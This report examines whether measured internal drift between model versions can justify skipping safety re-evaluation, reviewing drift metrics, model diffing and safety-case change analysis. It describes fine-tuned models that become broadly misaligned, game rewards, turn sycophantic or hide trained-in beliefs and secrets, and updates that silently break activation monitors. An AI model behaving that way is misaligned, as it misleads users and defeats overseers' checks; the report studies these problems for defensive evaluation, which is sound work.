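# Can measurements of internal change in an AI model justify skipping its re-evaluation?

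## Background: model updates, safety cases and the question of reusing old evidence

Developers of large language models keep changing them after release. A developer usually runs a large set of safety tests on a strong new model before releasing it to the public, and after each later change someone has to decide how many of those tests to repeat. One proposal for making that decision easier is to measure how much the model's internals have changed since the tests, and to base the decision wholly or partly on that measurement.

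Suppose a company released an assistant in March after two months of testing. In June its engineers give the model two more weeks of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so that it handles spreadsheets better and apologises less. The release team has test results only for the March version, covering weapons-related knowledge, hacking skill, refusals of harmful requests and the model's conduct when it works unattended. Repeating every test would delay the launch by weeks, but without any new tests the team would be releasing an untested model because it resembles a tested one. The team will probably repeat some of the tests, and it has to give a reason for its choice.

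The example is invented, but its pace of updates is ordinary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades about ten weeks after the previous versions came out. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. Each update included new post-training. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also describes business customers that adapt models for legal research or medical triage, and providers that update a model without changing its name.

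### What an update changes

A language model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in today's deployed models they stay fixed while the model answers users. Activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes again for every input as it works from the prompt to the next word of the reply.

A toy network with a single unit shows how weights and activations are related. The unit multiplies its two inputs by the weights 0.5 and −1 and adds the products, so the inputs 4 and 1 give an activation of 1. If the first weight rises to 0.6, the same inputs give 1.4. For the inputs 0 and 1, however, the activation stays at −1, because the altered weight multiplies a zero. The same change to the weights can therefore alter activations on one prompt and not on another, so a comparison of two model versions by their activations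 can depend on the prompts chosen, whatever formula summarizes the differences.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, which changes its weights. OpenAI says its post-training begins with fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In this report, a model update is any such change to a deployed model's weights, or compression, which usually stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run.

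Safety training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that nothing protects these changes from later training. Two weeks of training on spreadsheet tasks could therefore overwrite part of what made the model refuse harmful requests.

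### What a full re-evaluation takes

A full re-evaluation repeats all the capability, behaviour and safeguard tests that supported the release of the earlier version, the reference model. This set of tests can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to about 210 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills and alignment. Computers can run many of the tests unattended, but some need people with rare skills. For the chemical and biological part, experts worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. In a separate exercise, five PhD-level biologists, paired with language-model specialists, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease.

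Testing a frontier model before release can take weeks. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to miclchen's list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses 20 business days as its benchmark. But some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks, often over a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers.

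The cost of computing is also an obstacle to re-evaluation, though probably the lesser one for a large developer. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models once through nine benchmarks for agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools) at about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. A single pass is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on one run may succeed only 25% of the time when the test requires success on eight runs in a row. Eight passes would cost roughly $320,000, which is affordable for a company that spends $50 million or more on training but often not for a university group or an outside auditor.

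The obvious way to reduce re-evaluation is to start with a light-touch evaluation, a short and mostly automated set of tests that decides whether more testing is needed. For question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the reported saving is at most a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than noticing that one has become slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. Stopping agents early saves money too, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks, so such tests can make a model look safer than it is.

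### The safety case, and where an update breaks it

The folder from March matters because an argument rests on it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, divide it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. It helps to write the assumptions out as a fourth line. For the invented assistant, with invented figures, the case on biological weapons might read:

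- Claim: the assistant, as the company serves it to the public, gives a novice no meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.
- Argument: the model refuses such requests, and a separate filter blocks the dangerous answers that slip through.
- Evidence: the model refused 1,990 of 2,000 test requests, the filter caught the other ten, and expert testers found no way past both in three weeks.
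- Assumptions: the model that users reach is the model that the company tested, the test requests resemble what an attacker would try, and the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

Real safety cases are far longer. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct one for a frontier model, and they list how far evaluations generalise as one of the open problems.

The June update doesn't change the wording of the claim unless the new version also gains tools or a new group of users. The evidence is still accurate as a record of March, but the first assumption becomes false as soon as the weights change. To keep using the old evidence, the team must replace that assumption with the weaker one that the update changed nothing the evidence depends on. The update may also weaken the argument, because its refusal step depends directly on the weights. The filter is unaffected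 if it reads only text, but some developers use activation monitors, small classifiers that read the model's activations to flag harmful processing, and an update can shift the activations these classifiers were fitted to.

Published risk arguments have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case about hidden misalignment on the claim (numbered 3.3) that the specific training processes used for the models it covers are somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment. Two more weeks of training would add a process that the claim does not cover.

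Developers nonetheless routinely use evidence about one model to assess another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer may infer that a new model poses less risk if it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on this kind of reasoning, using the earlier assessment of the more capable Claude Fable 5. Developers also reuse evidence within a single release. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.1, participants generally used an earlier snapshot without harmlessness training, which Anthropic judged to be representative of the final model. Anthropic also says that it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not push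 the frontier. The first two of these inferences compare how models score or behave. A drift metric would instead measure how far an updated model's weights or activations have moved from those of the reference model.

### Two uses of a drift reading

A release team can use a measurement of drift in two ways. With a waiver, the team treats low measured drift as evidence of safety and skips or shrinks the full re-evaluation. With a trigger, the team starts a full re-evaluation when measured drift is high, and concludes nothing from a low reading. A waiver is sound only if very few updates with low readings are harmful. A trigger has a much weaker requirement, which is that high readings identify harmful updates better than chance, by enough to justify the extra testing.

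A hypothetical example shows how the errors differ. A developer makes 100 updates, of which 5 are harmful. The metric is high for 4 of the harmful updates and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. If the developer uses a high reading to trigger a full re-evaluation, it runs 23 of them, and 19 find nothing, each wasting money and several weeks. The harmful update with a low reading still goes through whatever tests the developer would have run anyway. If the developer instead uses a low reading to waive re-evaluation, it waives 77, and the one harmful update among them reaches users with little or no testing. That rate of one in 77 is much lower than the original one in 20, but whether it is low enough depends on the harm. Avoiding 76 unnecessary evaluations justifies missing an update that makes the assistant rude, but not one that helps someone make a pathogen.

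A missed harmful change is also harder to notice than an unnecessary evaluation, which shows up in the budget. The missed change creates false assurance, and because the developer skipped the tests that could have exposed it, they may learn of it from users or not at all. A record of past waivers with no known problems is therefore weak evidence that waiving is safe, unless someone fully tests a sample of the waived updates.

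In practice, a single rule can both trigger re-evaluation and waive it, even if nobody says so. For future models that keep learning while they serve users, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and would automatically start a re-evaluation if it went further. If nobody tests the models that stay within the bound, the rule also waives their re-evaluation. The rule is purely a trigger only if updates below the threshold get the same tests they would have got without the metric.

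### Why small updates cause concern

Reusing old evidence is risky because small changes to training can have broad effects on a model's behaviour. The best-known evidence for this is a 2025 experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) review and extend in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole and no comment. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching. Models trained on the unrequested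 insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a team that repeated only its refusal tests could easily have missed the change.

No developer would choose that dataset for a product, but the harm can also arise by accident. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2025 in which a model learned to game its reward during routine training on coding tasks and became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safety training, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes for text models and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found for models that take audio. These updates look small from the outside, in their data or their purpose. The case for waivers depends on a separate question, whether the changes inside the model were also small.

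In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions, and within days the company began to withdraw it. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The automated tests had generally looked good, users in a small trial had liked the model, and only some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The episode counts against approving an update because it seems minor, and almost as strongly against relying on a fixed list of behavioural tests. OpenAI's account mentions no measurement of internal change, so it is unknown whether such a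 measurement would have shown anything unusual.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the release team in June should do with a drift reading. Some think a low enough reading can justify a smaller re-evaluation than the reference model received. Others would start a full re-evaluation because of a high reading but would never skip any tests because of a low one. Still others think the team should rely on tests of the updated model's behaviour, whatever the internal measurements show.

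## What the measurements of internal change compute

The release team in June could compute its drift reading in several ways, and two of them may lead to opposite conclusions about the same update. The crudest is to subtract one version's weights from the other's. Other methods compare the two versions' activations on chosen prompts, or track a single direction inside the model that matters for refusals. The most specific methods produce words or features that suggest what the new training taught the model, so they describe a change more than they measure it.

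### Distance between the weights

Write the weights of the reference model as one long list, w₁, w₂ and so on, and those of the update as w′₁, w′₂ and so on. The usual distance (the L2 distance, or Frobenius norm when the weights form a matrix) squares each difference, adds the squares and takes the root:

‖W′ − W‖ = √( Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)² )

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning keep this distance small during training, on the assumption that a model close to the safe one stays safe (Lu, Sha and colleagues, *Safety Anchor*, 2026).

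The distance means little on its own because it grows with the size of the model. If every weight moves by 0.001, the distance is 1 for a model with a million weights and 10 for one with a hundred million. In the small supervised fine-tunes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), the distance depended on the model and the training settings, and hardly at all on the particular examples. Two runs on different samples of training data moved Qwen2.5-0.5B by 10.4 and 10.5, and two such runs moved SmolLM2-360M by 14.9 and 14.8.

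Dividing by the size of the reference weights, ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖, makes models of different sizes easier to compare. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a variant with absolute values in place of squares:

σ = Σ |w′ᵢ − wᵢ| / ( Σ |wᵢ| + Σ |w′ᵢ| )

For a small change, the denominator is about twice the total size of the weights, so a σ of 0.00143 means that the weights moved by about 0.3% of their size. Qwen2.5-32B had this value after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.00347 after supervised fine-tuning. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 0.00136 after reinforcement learning and 0.00944 after supervised fine-tuning.

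*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports changes of a similar order. Reinforcement learning with full fine-tuning changed the main weight groups of a 14-billion-parameter model by about 0.001 of their size. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, changed those of a 32-billion-parameter model by about 0.00015. The two models also differ in size and precision, so LoRA may not account for the whole gap. A count of changed weights is meaningless without the threshold for counting a weight as changed. No weight in either model moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its weight matrix, so none changed by that threshold. If any difference counts, nearly all attention and MLP weights changed in the fine-tunes of *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, where at most about one in 100,000 kept its exact original value.

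Calculating weight distance requires both sets of weights in the same arrangement, but no prompts, and an ordinary computer can do it by reading the two files once. The result doesn't measure what the weights do. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case. If one layer's activations pass through an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights absorb the inverse of A, the output stays the same. Two models could therefore give identical answers even though their weights are far apart. Models whose weights are close together can also behave differently, since a small change may fall on weights that a rare but dangerous kind of request depends on.

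### Mean distance between activations

To bring the prompts in, the team runs both versions on the same reference inputs and compares what happens inside. Let h(x) be the list of activations that the reference model computes for prompt x at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word), and h′(x) the same list for the update. The mean distance over n prompts is

D = (1/n) Σ ‖h′(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)‖

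Lu and colleagues call this kind of distance from a frozen, safety-trained reference "embedding drift". Measuring it requires access to the activations and one pass of each model over each prompt, which for a thousand short prompts is a trivial amount of compute for a developer.

Averaging can hide a large change on a single input. Suppose the team uses 1,000 reference inputs, and the activations move by 0.1 on 999 of them and by 10 on the last, which might be the only one about growing a pathogen. The mean is (999 × 0.1 + 10) / 1,000, or about 0.11, close to the 0.1 it would be if the activations had moved by 0.1 on every input. The 99th percentile is still 0.1. The root mean square is 0.33, which is at least noticeable, and the maximum is 10. But a single garbled input can set the maximum, so a team would probably want to see the whole distribution and read the inputs with the largest changes.

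A few very large activations can also dominate the distance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. A 1% change in an activation of 8,000 moves it by 80, which is more than any activation in the Llama model. A threshold for D that suits one model may therefore be useless for another, and even within one model D may depend on a handful of coordinates. Dividing by the length of h(x) makes thresholds more comparable across models, but a few coordinates can still dominate the result. The cosine between h(x) and h′(x) measures only the change in direction, and a very large coordinate dominates that too.

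### Centred kernel alignment

Subtracting activations coordinate by coordinate makes sense only if each coordinate has the same role in both versions. That is plausible after a short fine-tune but false for two networks trained separately. To match up the layers of such networks, Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the prompts' activations relate to one another in each network instead of comparing individual coordinates.

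The calculation starts with a table X, which has one row for each prompt and one column for each activation in the layer, and a matching table Y for the update. In both tables the team subtracts each column's average, which is the centring. It then multiplies every pair of rows together (a dot product), which gives a new table of how alike each version represents any two prompts. CKA is the cosine between the two new tables, each read as one long list. In its linear form, the same quantity comes out of a shorter formula:

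CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − CKA can serve as a drift metric.

CKA stays the same if the whole activation space rotates or if every activation is multiplied by the same factor. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, partly because reordering the neurons of a layer is a special case of rotation and makes no difference to a network. They did not want CKA to stay the same under every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions more than others. They proved that any index that does so gives the same score to all representations with at least as many activations as prompts, leaving aside degenerate cases. Such an index would give no information about a layer of 4,096 activations measured on 1,000 prompts.

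CKA ignores rotation, which is useful for comparing unrelated networks but risky for a release team. Suppose four prompts have activations at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and an update rotates the space by 90 degrees, so that (1,0) becomes (0,1). The numerator and denominator of the formula are both 8, so CKA is exactly 1. But if the developer has an activation monitor that raises an alarm when the first coordinate is high, its reading for the prompt at (1,0) falls from 1 to 0. If later layers undo the rotation, the model's answers don't change either, and a team relying on the CKA score would release the model with a monitor that no longer works.

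Partial versions of this problem do occur, though a fine-tune is unlikely to produce an exact quarter turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe, the kind of classifier behind an activation monitor, gets worse on another checkpoint of the same model. One remedy is to report the cosine for each prompt (0 in the quarter-turn example) beside CKA, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does for every layer of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2.

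Using too few prompts can also produce a high CKA. Each prompt is perfectly similar to itself in both versions, and these self-comparisons raise the score. If the two tables held only unrelated random noise, the expected CKA would be roughly p / (p + n), for p activations and n prompts. With 4,096 activations, 100 prompts give about 0.98, and even 10,000 give 0.29. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, and corrected formulas leave out the self-comparisons. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no correction can remove CKA's bias entirely.

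They study an alternative without the normalization. If S(X,Y) is the average product of the two centred tables of dot products, then

CKD² = S(X,X) + S(Y,Y) − 2 S(X,Y)

This squared distance has an unbiased estimate. Its error shrinks as the numbers of prompts and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions in the space of possible inputs. A waiver would apply when the true distance is at or near zero, but there the usual way of computing error bars, resampling the data many times, becomes unreliable. Xiong and colleagues advise other methods in this case, such as a permutation test.

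Low CKA values are also hard to interpret. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to lower the CKA between them. CKA fell, but the models' outputs stayed very similar. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same thing and still not have a CKA near 1, because rescaled, duplicated or redundant features change the score. Large activations distort the score too. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA, which is a sensible precaution but would also hide any change confined to those five.

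CKA needs the same access as the mean distance and somewhat more memory. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes it in small batches because the simple method keeps the activations for the whole dataset in memory at once. For 10,000 prompts, with one token kept from each and a layer of 4,096 activations, those activations take about 160 megabytes per layer and version, so memory becomes a constraint only if the team stores activations for every token.

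### The angle between refusal directions

The measures described so far count all internal change equally, whether or not it is related to safety. Another approach tracks one safety-relevant feature of the activation space across versions, usually the refusal direction. Increasing a model's activations along this direction can make it refuse, and removing their component along it can make it comply, which is evidence that the direction causally influences refusals.

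Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, extract it separately at each layer. They run the model on a set of malicious instructions, record the activations at the final token of each, and average them to get μ. They do the same with benign instructions to get ν. The refusal direction is the difference, r = μ − ν, scaled to length 1. They then repeat the extraction on the updated model to get r′ and compute

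cos θ = (r · r′) / ( ‖r‖ ‖r′‖ )

In two dimensions, suppose malicious prompts average (3,1) in the reference model and benign ones average (1,1). The difference is (2,0). If the update moves the malicious average to (2,2) and leaves the benign one unchanged, the difference becomes (1,1). The angle between the old and new differences is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 0.71.

Du and colleagues tracked the angle while they trained LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 for ten passes over a mixture of logic problems and general dialogue. The direction drifted in all three models, fastest during the first pass. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two LLaMA models and was larger in the middle layers of Qwen2. Du and colleagues suspect that this drift is one reason fine-tuning weakens refusals.

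The measurement takes little compute because it needs only two sets of prompts and the activations, with no training. However, the scaling step discards the length of μ − ν, which matters. If the update in the example had moved the malicious average to (1.2,1), the difference would be (0.2,0). The cosine would still be 1, although the gap between malicious and benign prompts had shrunk to a tenth of its size. A careful team would also report the length of μ − ν and keep the sign of the cosine. Du and colleagues use the cosine's absolute value, which would count a completely flipped direction as no drift.

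The result also depends on the prompts that define the direction. Barez and colleagues use prompts that the model refuses and matched prompts with which it should comply. These are not quite the same as malicious and benign prompts, because a model may answer some malicious requests. They warn that refusal directions are constructed and interpreted differently across models and experiments. A model could also become deceptive but still refuse as before, with its refusal direction intact.

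### Model diffing: what changed, and not only how much

Model diffing is a search for the features or mechanisms that differ between two versions of a model. Its output is usually a list, which a person or another model has to interpret.

One method needs little more than subtraction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two:

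δⱼ = (1/n) Σ ( h′ⱼ(xᵢ) − hⱼ(xᵢ) )

The index j is the token's position. This formula averages the difference vectors themselves, while the mean distance D averages their lengths. Changes that point in different directions on different texts therefore cancel, leaving the shift that fine-tuning added on all of them. CKA does not detect a shift that is the same on every prompt, because centring subtracts it. Such a shift also cancels in the refusal direction, which is a difference between two averages.

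The researchers turned this shift into readable text in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. They also steered the model, which means they added a multiple of the shift to its activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they steered a model that had learned false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write instructions for baking a cake.

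The test covered 33 deliberately odd models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned through training on bad advice, six were hiding a secret word, and one had learned to love cats from training only on number sequences. GPT-5 served as investigator. With the diffing results and five questions to put to both versions of each model, it identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an investigator with fifty questions and no diffing results. Identifying the broad objective is a modest target, such as recognising that the training was about cake baking. The investigator got most of the details right for only 30%. The diffing results alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

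These models were probably too easy a test. Each was trained on data about a single subject, so a constant push towards that subject helped on every example, and Minder and colleagues regard the traces as a form of overfitting. When they mixed in as many ordinary texts as fine-tuning documents, the investigator's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower in every setting. Broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make chat assistants left minimal traces or none. The June update, two weeks of varied post-training, probably resembles these harder cases more than it resembles the cake-baking model.

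Sparse dictionaries offer more detail for much more work. A dictionary learns a large set of directions, called features, such that a few of them at a time add up to any given activation. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two versions together. It uses one set of feature strengths, f, but gives each feature j a separate vector in each version:

h(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ  and  h′(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) d′ⱼ

If d′ⱼ is long and dⱼ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the updated model. The ratio ‖d′ⱼ‖ / (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) ranges from 0 to 1, and is near 1 for such a feature and near 0.5 for a shared one. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and its supervised fine-tune, and another on the base model and a version tuned with reinforcement learning. In both cases, most features had ratios around 0.5, and few belonged mainly to one model.

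Those rare features are the interesting ones, but some are not actually new. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an old feature, and Barez and colleagues warn that present dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. Some training objectives also make features look new when they are not. The survey therefore treats each apparently new feature as a hypothesis to test further, for example by changing the feature's strength and observing the model's behavior. Another approach trains a dictionary on the base model, then continues its training in stages that change the data and the model separately. A feature counts as new only if it needs both the new model and the new data. These methods require training on large collections of activations, and repeating that for every update would be a substantial project.

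The cheapest kind of diffing does not look at activations at all. Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the reference model's score for token v after the text x from the update's score:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓ′ᵛ(x) − ℓᵛ(x)

At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the two versions. It then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded. A variant uses matrix factorization to sort the tokens into topics. The method needs only the logits and, in its current form, a tokenizer that both versions share, so someone without access to the activations could use it.

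The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that held 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. This is impressive, but matching tokens to beliefs is much easier with a list of the beliefs. An auditor who saw "iron" and "sodium" among the top tokens might not guess that the belief was about quoting atomic numbers. Kocher and colleagues also compared their method directly with the activation-difference method on Qwen3 1.7B, mixing up to two parts of ordinary text with one part of fine-tuning data. Their method found more relevant tokens at every mixture they tried. In many cases, heavier mixing raised the scores of pornographic words,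 so a prominent token isn't always a clue to what the developer was trying to teach.

### Choices that alter any reading

After choosing a formula, a team also has to choose where in the model to apply it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with their fine-tuned versions and found the largest drops in CKA in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where it fell to between 0.7 and 0.9. Averaging over all layers makes such a change look smaller. If three of 32 layers have a CKA of 0.5 and the rest are unchanged, the average is still about 0.95.

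Activations early in a text carry different information from those at the end of a request, so the choice of token position affects the measurement. Minder and colleagues read activations at the first five tokens and found that later positions generally held less information about the fine-tuning. Du and colleagues read activations at the final token of an instruction, when the model has processed the whole request. Averaging over every token mixes the two kinds of information and gives long prompts more weight than short ones.

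The result can depend heavily on the reference inputs. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared checkpoints trained to translate from English into different Indian languages. At layer 36, CKA between the same checkpoints was often above 0.95 on the English text and in some cases below 0.20 on text in the target language. Logit differences also depend on the inputs. When Kocher and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with multilingual text, words for colours appeared, which matched a hidden belief about answers in Spanish. Grade-school mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A team that draws its reference inputs from typical customer traffic will measure how the update changed the model's handling of that traffic, and may miss changes that appear only on other inputs.

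The measured change also depends on which model is used as the reference. *GRRR* (2026) examined several models that had supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and split each model's total weight change into those two steps. The reinforcement-learning step was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the total. Even at 0.17, a step at right angles to the earlier change would increase the distance from the base model by only about 1.5%, so a team measuring from the base model would hardly notice it. Measuring from the previous release can miss change that accumulates over several updates. Ten updates that each move the model by 0.01 can leave it 0.1 away from the last version that anyone fully evaluated.

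## How re-evaluation is decided today: change analysis, law and company policy

Engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long used change impact analysis to decide how much to retest after a change. They work out which claims and evidence in a safety case the change affects, and redo only those. Parts of the European Union's Code of Practice take a similar approach. Under AI developers' own policies, the decision depends more on how capable the new version is and how much time has passed.

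### Tracing a change through a safety case

Engineers traditionally do this tracing by hand, asking of each test result whether it still supports the claims above it. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed automating part of the work. Each piece of evidence would carry a list of the inputs that produced it, with a version number for each. If a test used inputs a₁ to aₙ in versions v₁ to vₙ, its result is out of date when, for any i,

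current version of aᵢ > vᵢ

Programmers already use this idea to decide which files to recompile. The search can also include indirect inputs. If a table of failure modes relies on endurance tests of a component, and an analysis of how failures combine relies on that table, a new version of the component casts doubt on the test results, the table and the analysis.

Jaradat and Graydon's example is a fuel gauge for heavy road vehicles. A wrong reading can be dangerous because the engine powers the steering and brakes, and it stops if the fuel runs out. An engineer simplifies the software by merging two of its five threads. The check then flags a control-flow analysis based on the old architecture and a claim that refers to it. Evidence with no link to the architecture stays valid. When they proposed the method, its inventors had not yet built or tried it.

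In the invented assistant's safety case, the check would accept the tests of the text filter on stored examples as still valid after the June update, because the filter is their only input. It would flag the refusal rate, the weapons-knowledge scores and the three weeks of expert attacks, because they all have the March weights among their inputs. This is correct, but it saves almost no work. The fuel gauge has many parts with separate version numbers, so a change can be local, whereas the assistant's weights are a single part that nobody can split into those used for refusing and those used for filling in spreadsheets. A drift metric is attractive here because it would measure how much the model changed, but the team still couldn't tell from that amount which claims the change affects.

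The check also fails if a provider changes a model without changing its name or version number, as some do.

*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a more elaborate algorithm, GSN-IA. It takes the old system, the new system, a record of the differences, and a map that connects parts of the system to parts of the safety case, and marks each element of the case for revision, rechecking or reuse. The release team in June would like its expensive tests marked for reuse, but the algorithm can't do this without the map, and no such map exists for a language model, apart from fragments such as the refusal direction.

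*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) acknowledges that the full impact of a change to a machine-learning component may be hard to determine. It suggests a phased rollout, in which the change first reaches a few systems in a limited role. This helps with harms that appear quickly and that people recognise as harms, but users in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not recognise the sycophancy as harmful.

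Teams without a map can also sort changes by kind. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, lists fine-tuning, recalibrated sensors and new payloads among the changes that can invalidate a safety claim without any obvious failure. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which repeat selected old tests to check that what worked before still works. Changes to core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation of the whole system. An engineer can often tell in advance whether a change to a robot's gripper is minor or affects core behaviour, but a team may have to test a model's behaviour before it can tell whether two weeks of post-training changed it.

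Small changes to ordinary software can also be harmful. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses the episode to argue that one routine change, approved under ordinary oversight, can cause severe harm.

### Dynamic safety cases

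A conventional safety case changes little between certification and the next design change, so the case for a model that changes every few weeks may never settle. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Denney and colleagues were the first to present the dynamic safety case, which is kept up to date with data from the running system. Much of this work uses safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities that each have a bound and are connected to a particular claim. For the assistant's filter, an indicator might be the number of dangerous answers per million conversations that the filter misses and reviewers later find. In one approach, an indicator that crosses its bound refutes its claim. In another, counts from operation are used to gradually revise an earlier estimate of the risk, which suits rare events better.

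Cârlan and colleagues have proposed a Dynamic Safety Case Management System for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic, semi-automated way to revise a safety case over time. The system connects claims to live measurements through indicators and Checkable Safety Arguments, and its designers demonstrated it on a safety case about cyberattack skills. Such a system could quickly alert the release team when a claim has lost its support, but the team would still have to supply new support, which is the slow and costly part.

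Lee and colleagues also offer their own template for updates, the continuous-evolution pattern, whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the developer shows that the update went through a formal change-control procedure, that safety benchmarks reveal no statistically significant degradation compared with the prior version (or another suitable system), and that the indicators stay within bounds declared beforehand. An audit trail records the revalidation and the approval. Much of the pattern therefore relies on safety parity, meaning that the developer can show the new version is about as safe as an old one that somebody has already accepted, instead of making a fresh argument for its safety.

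The wording of the parity test matters a good deal. In the invented safety case, the March version failed to refuse 10 of 2,000 test requests. If the June version failed to refuse 18, its failure rate would be nearly double, but the update would still pass because the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A test with fewer requests would be even easier to pass.

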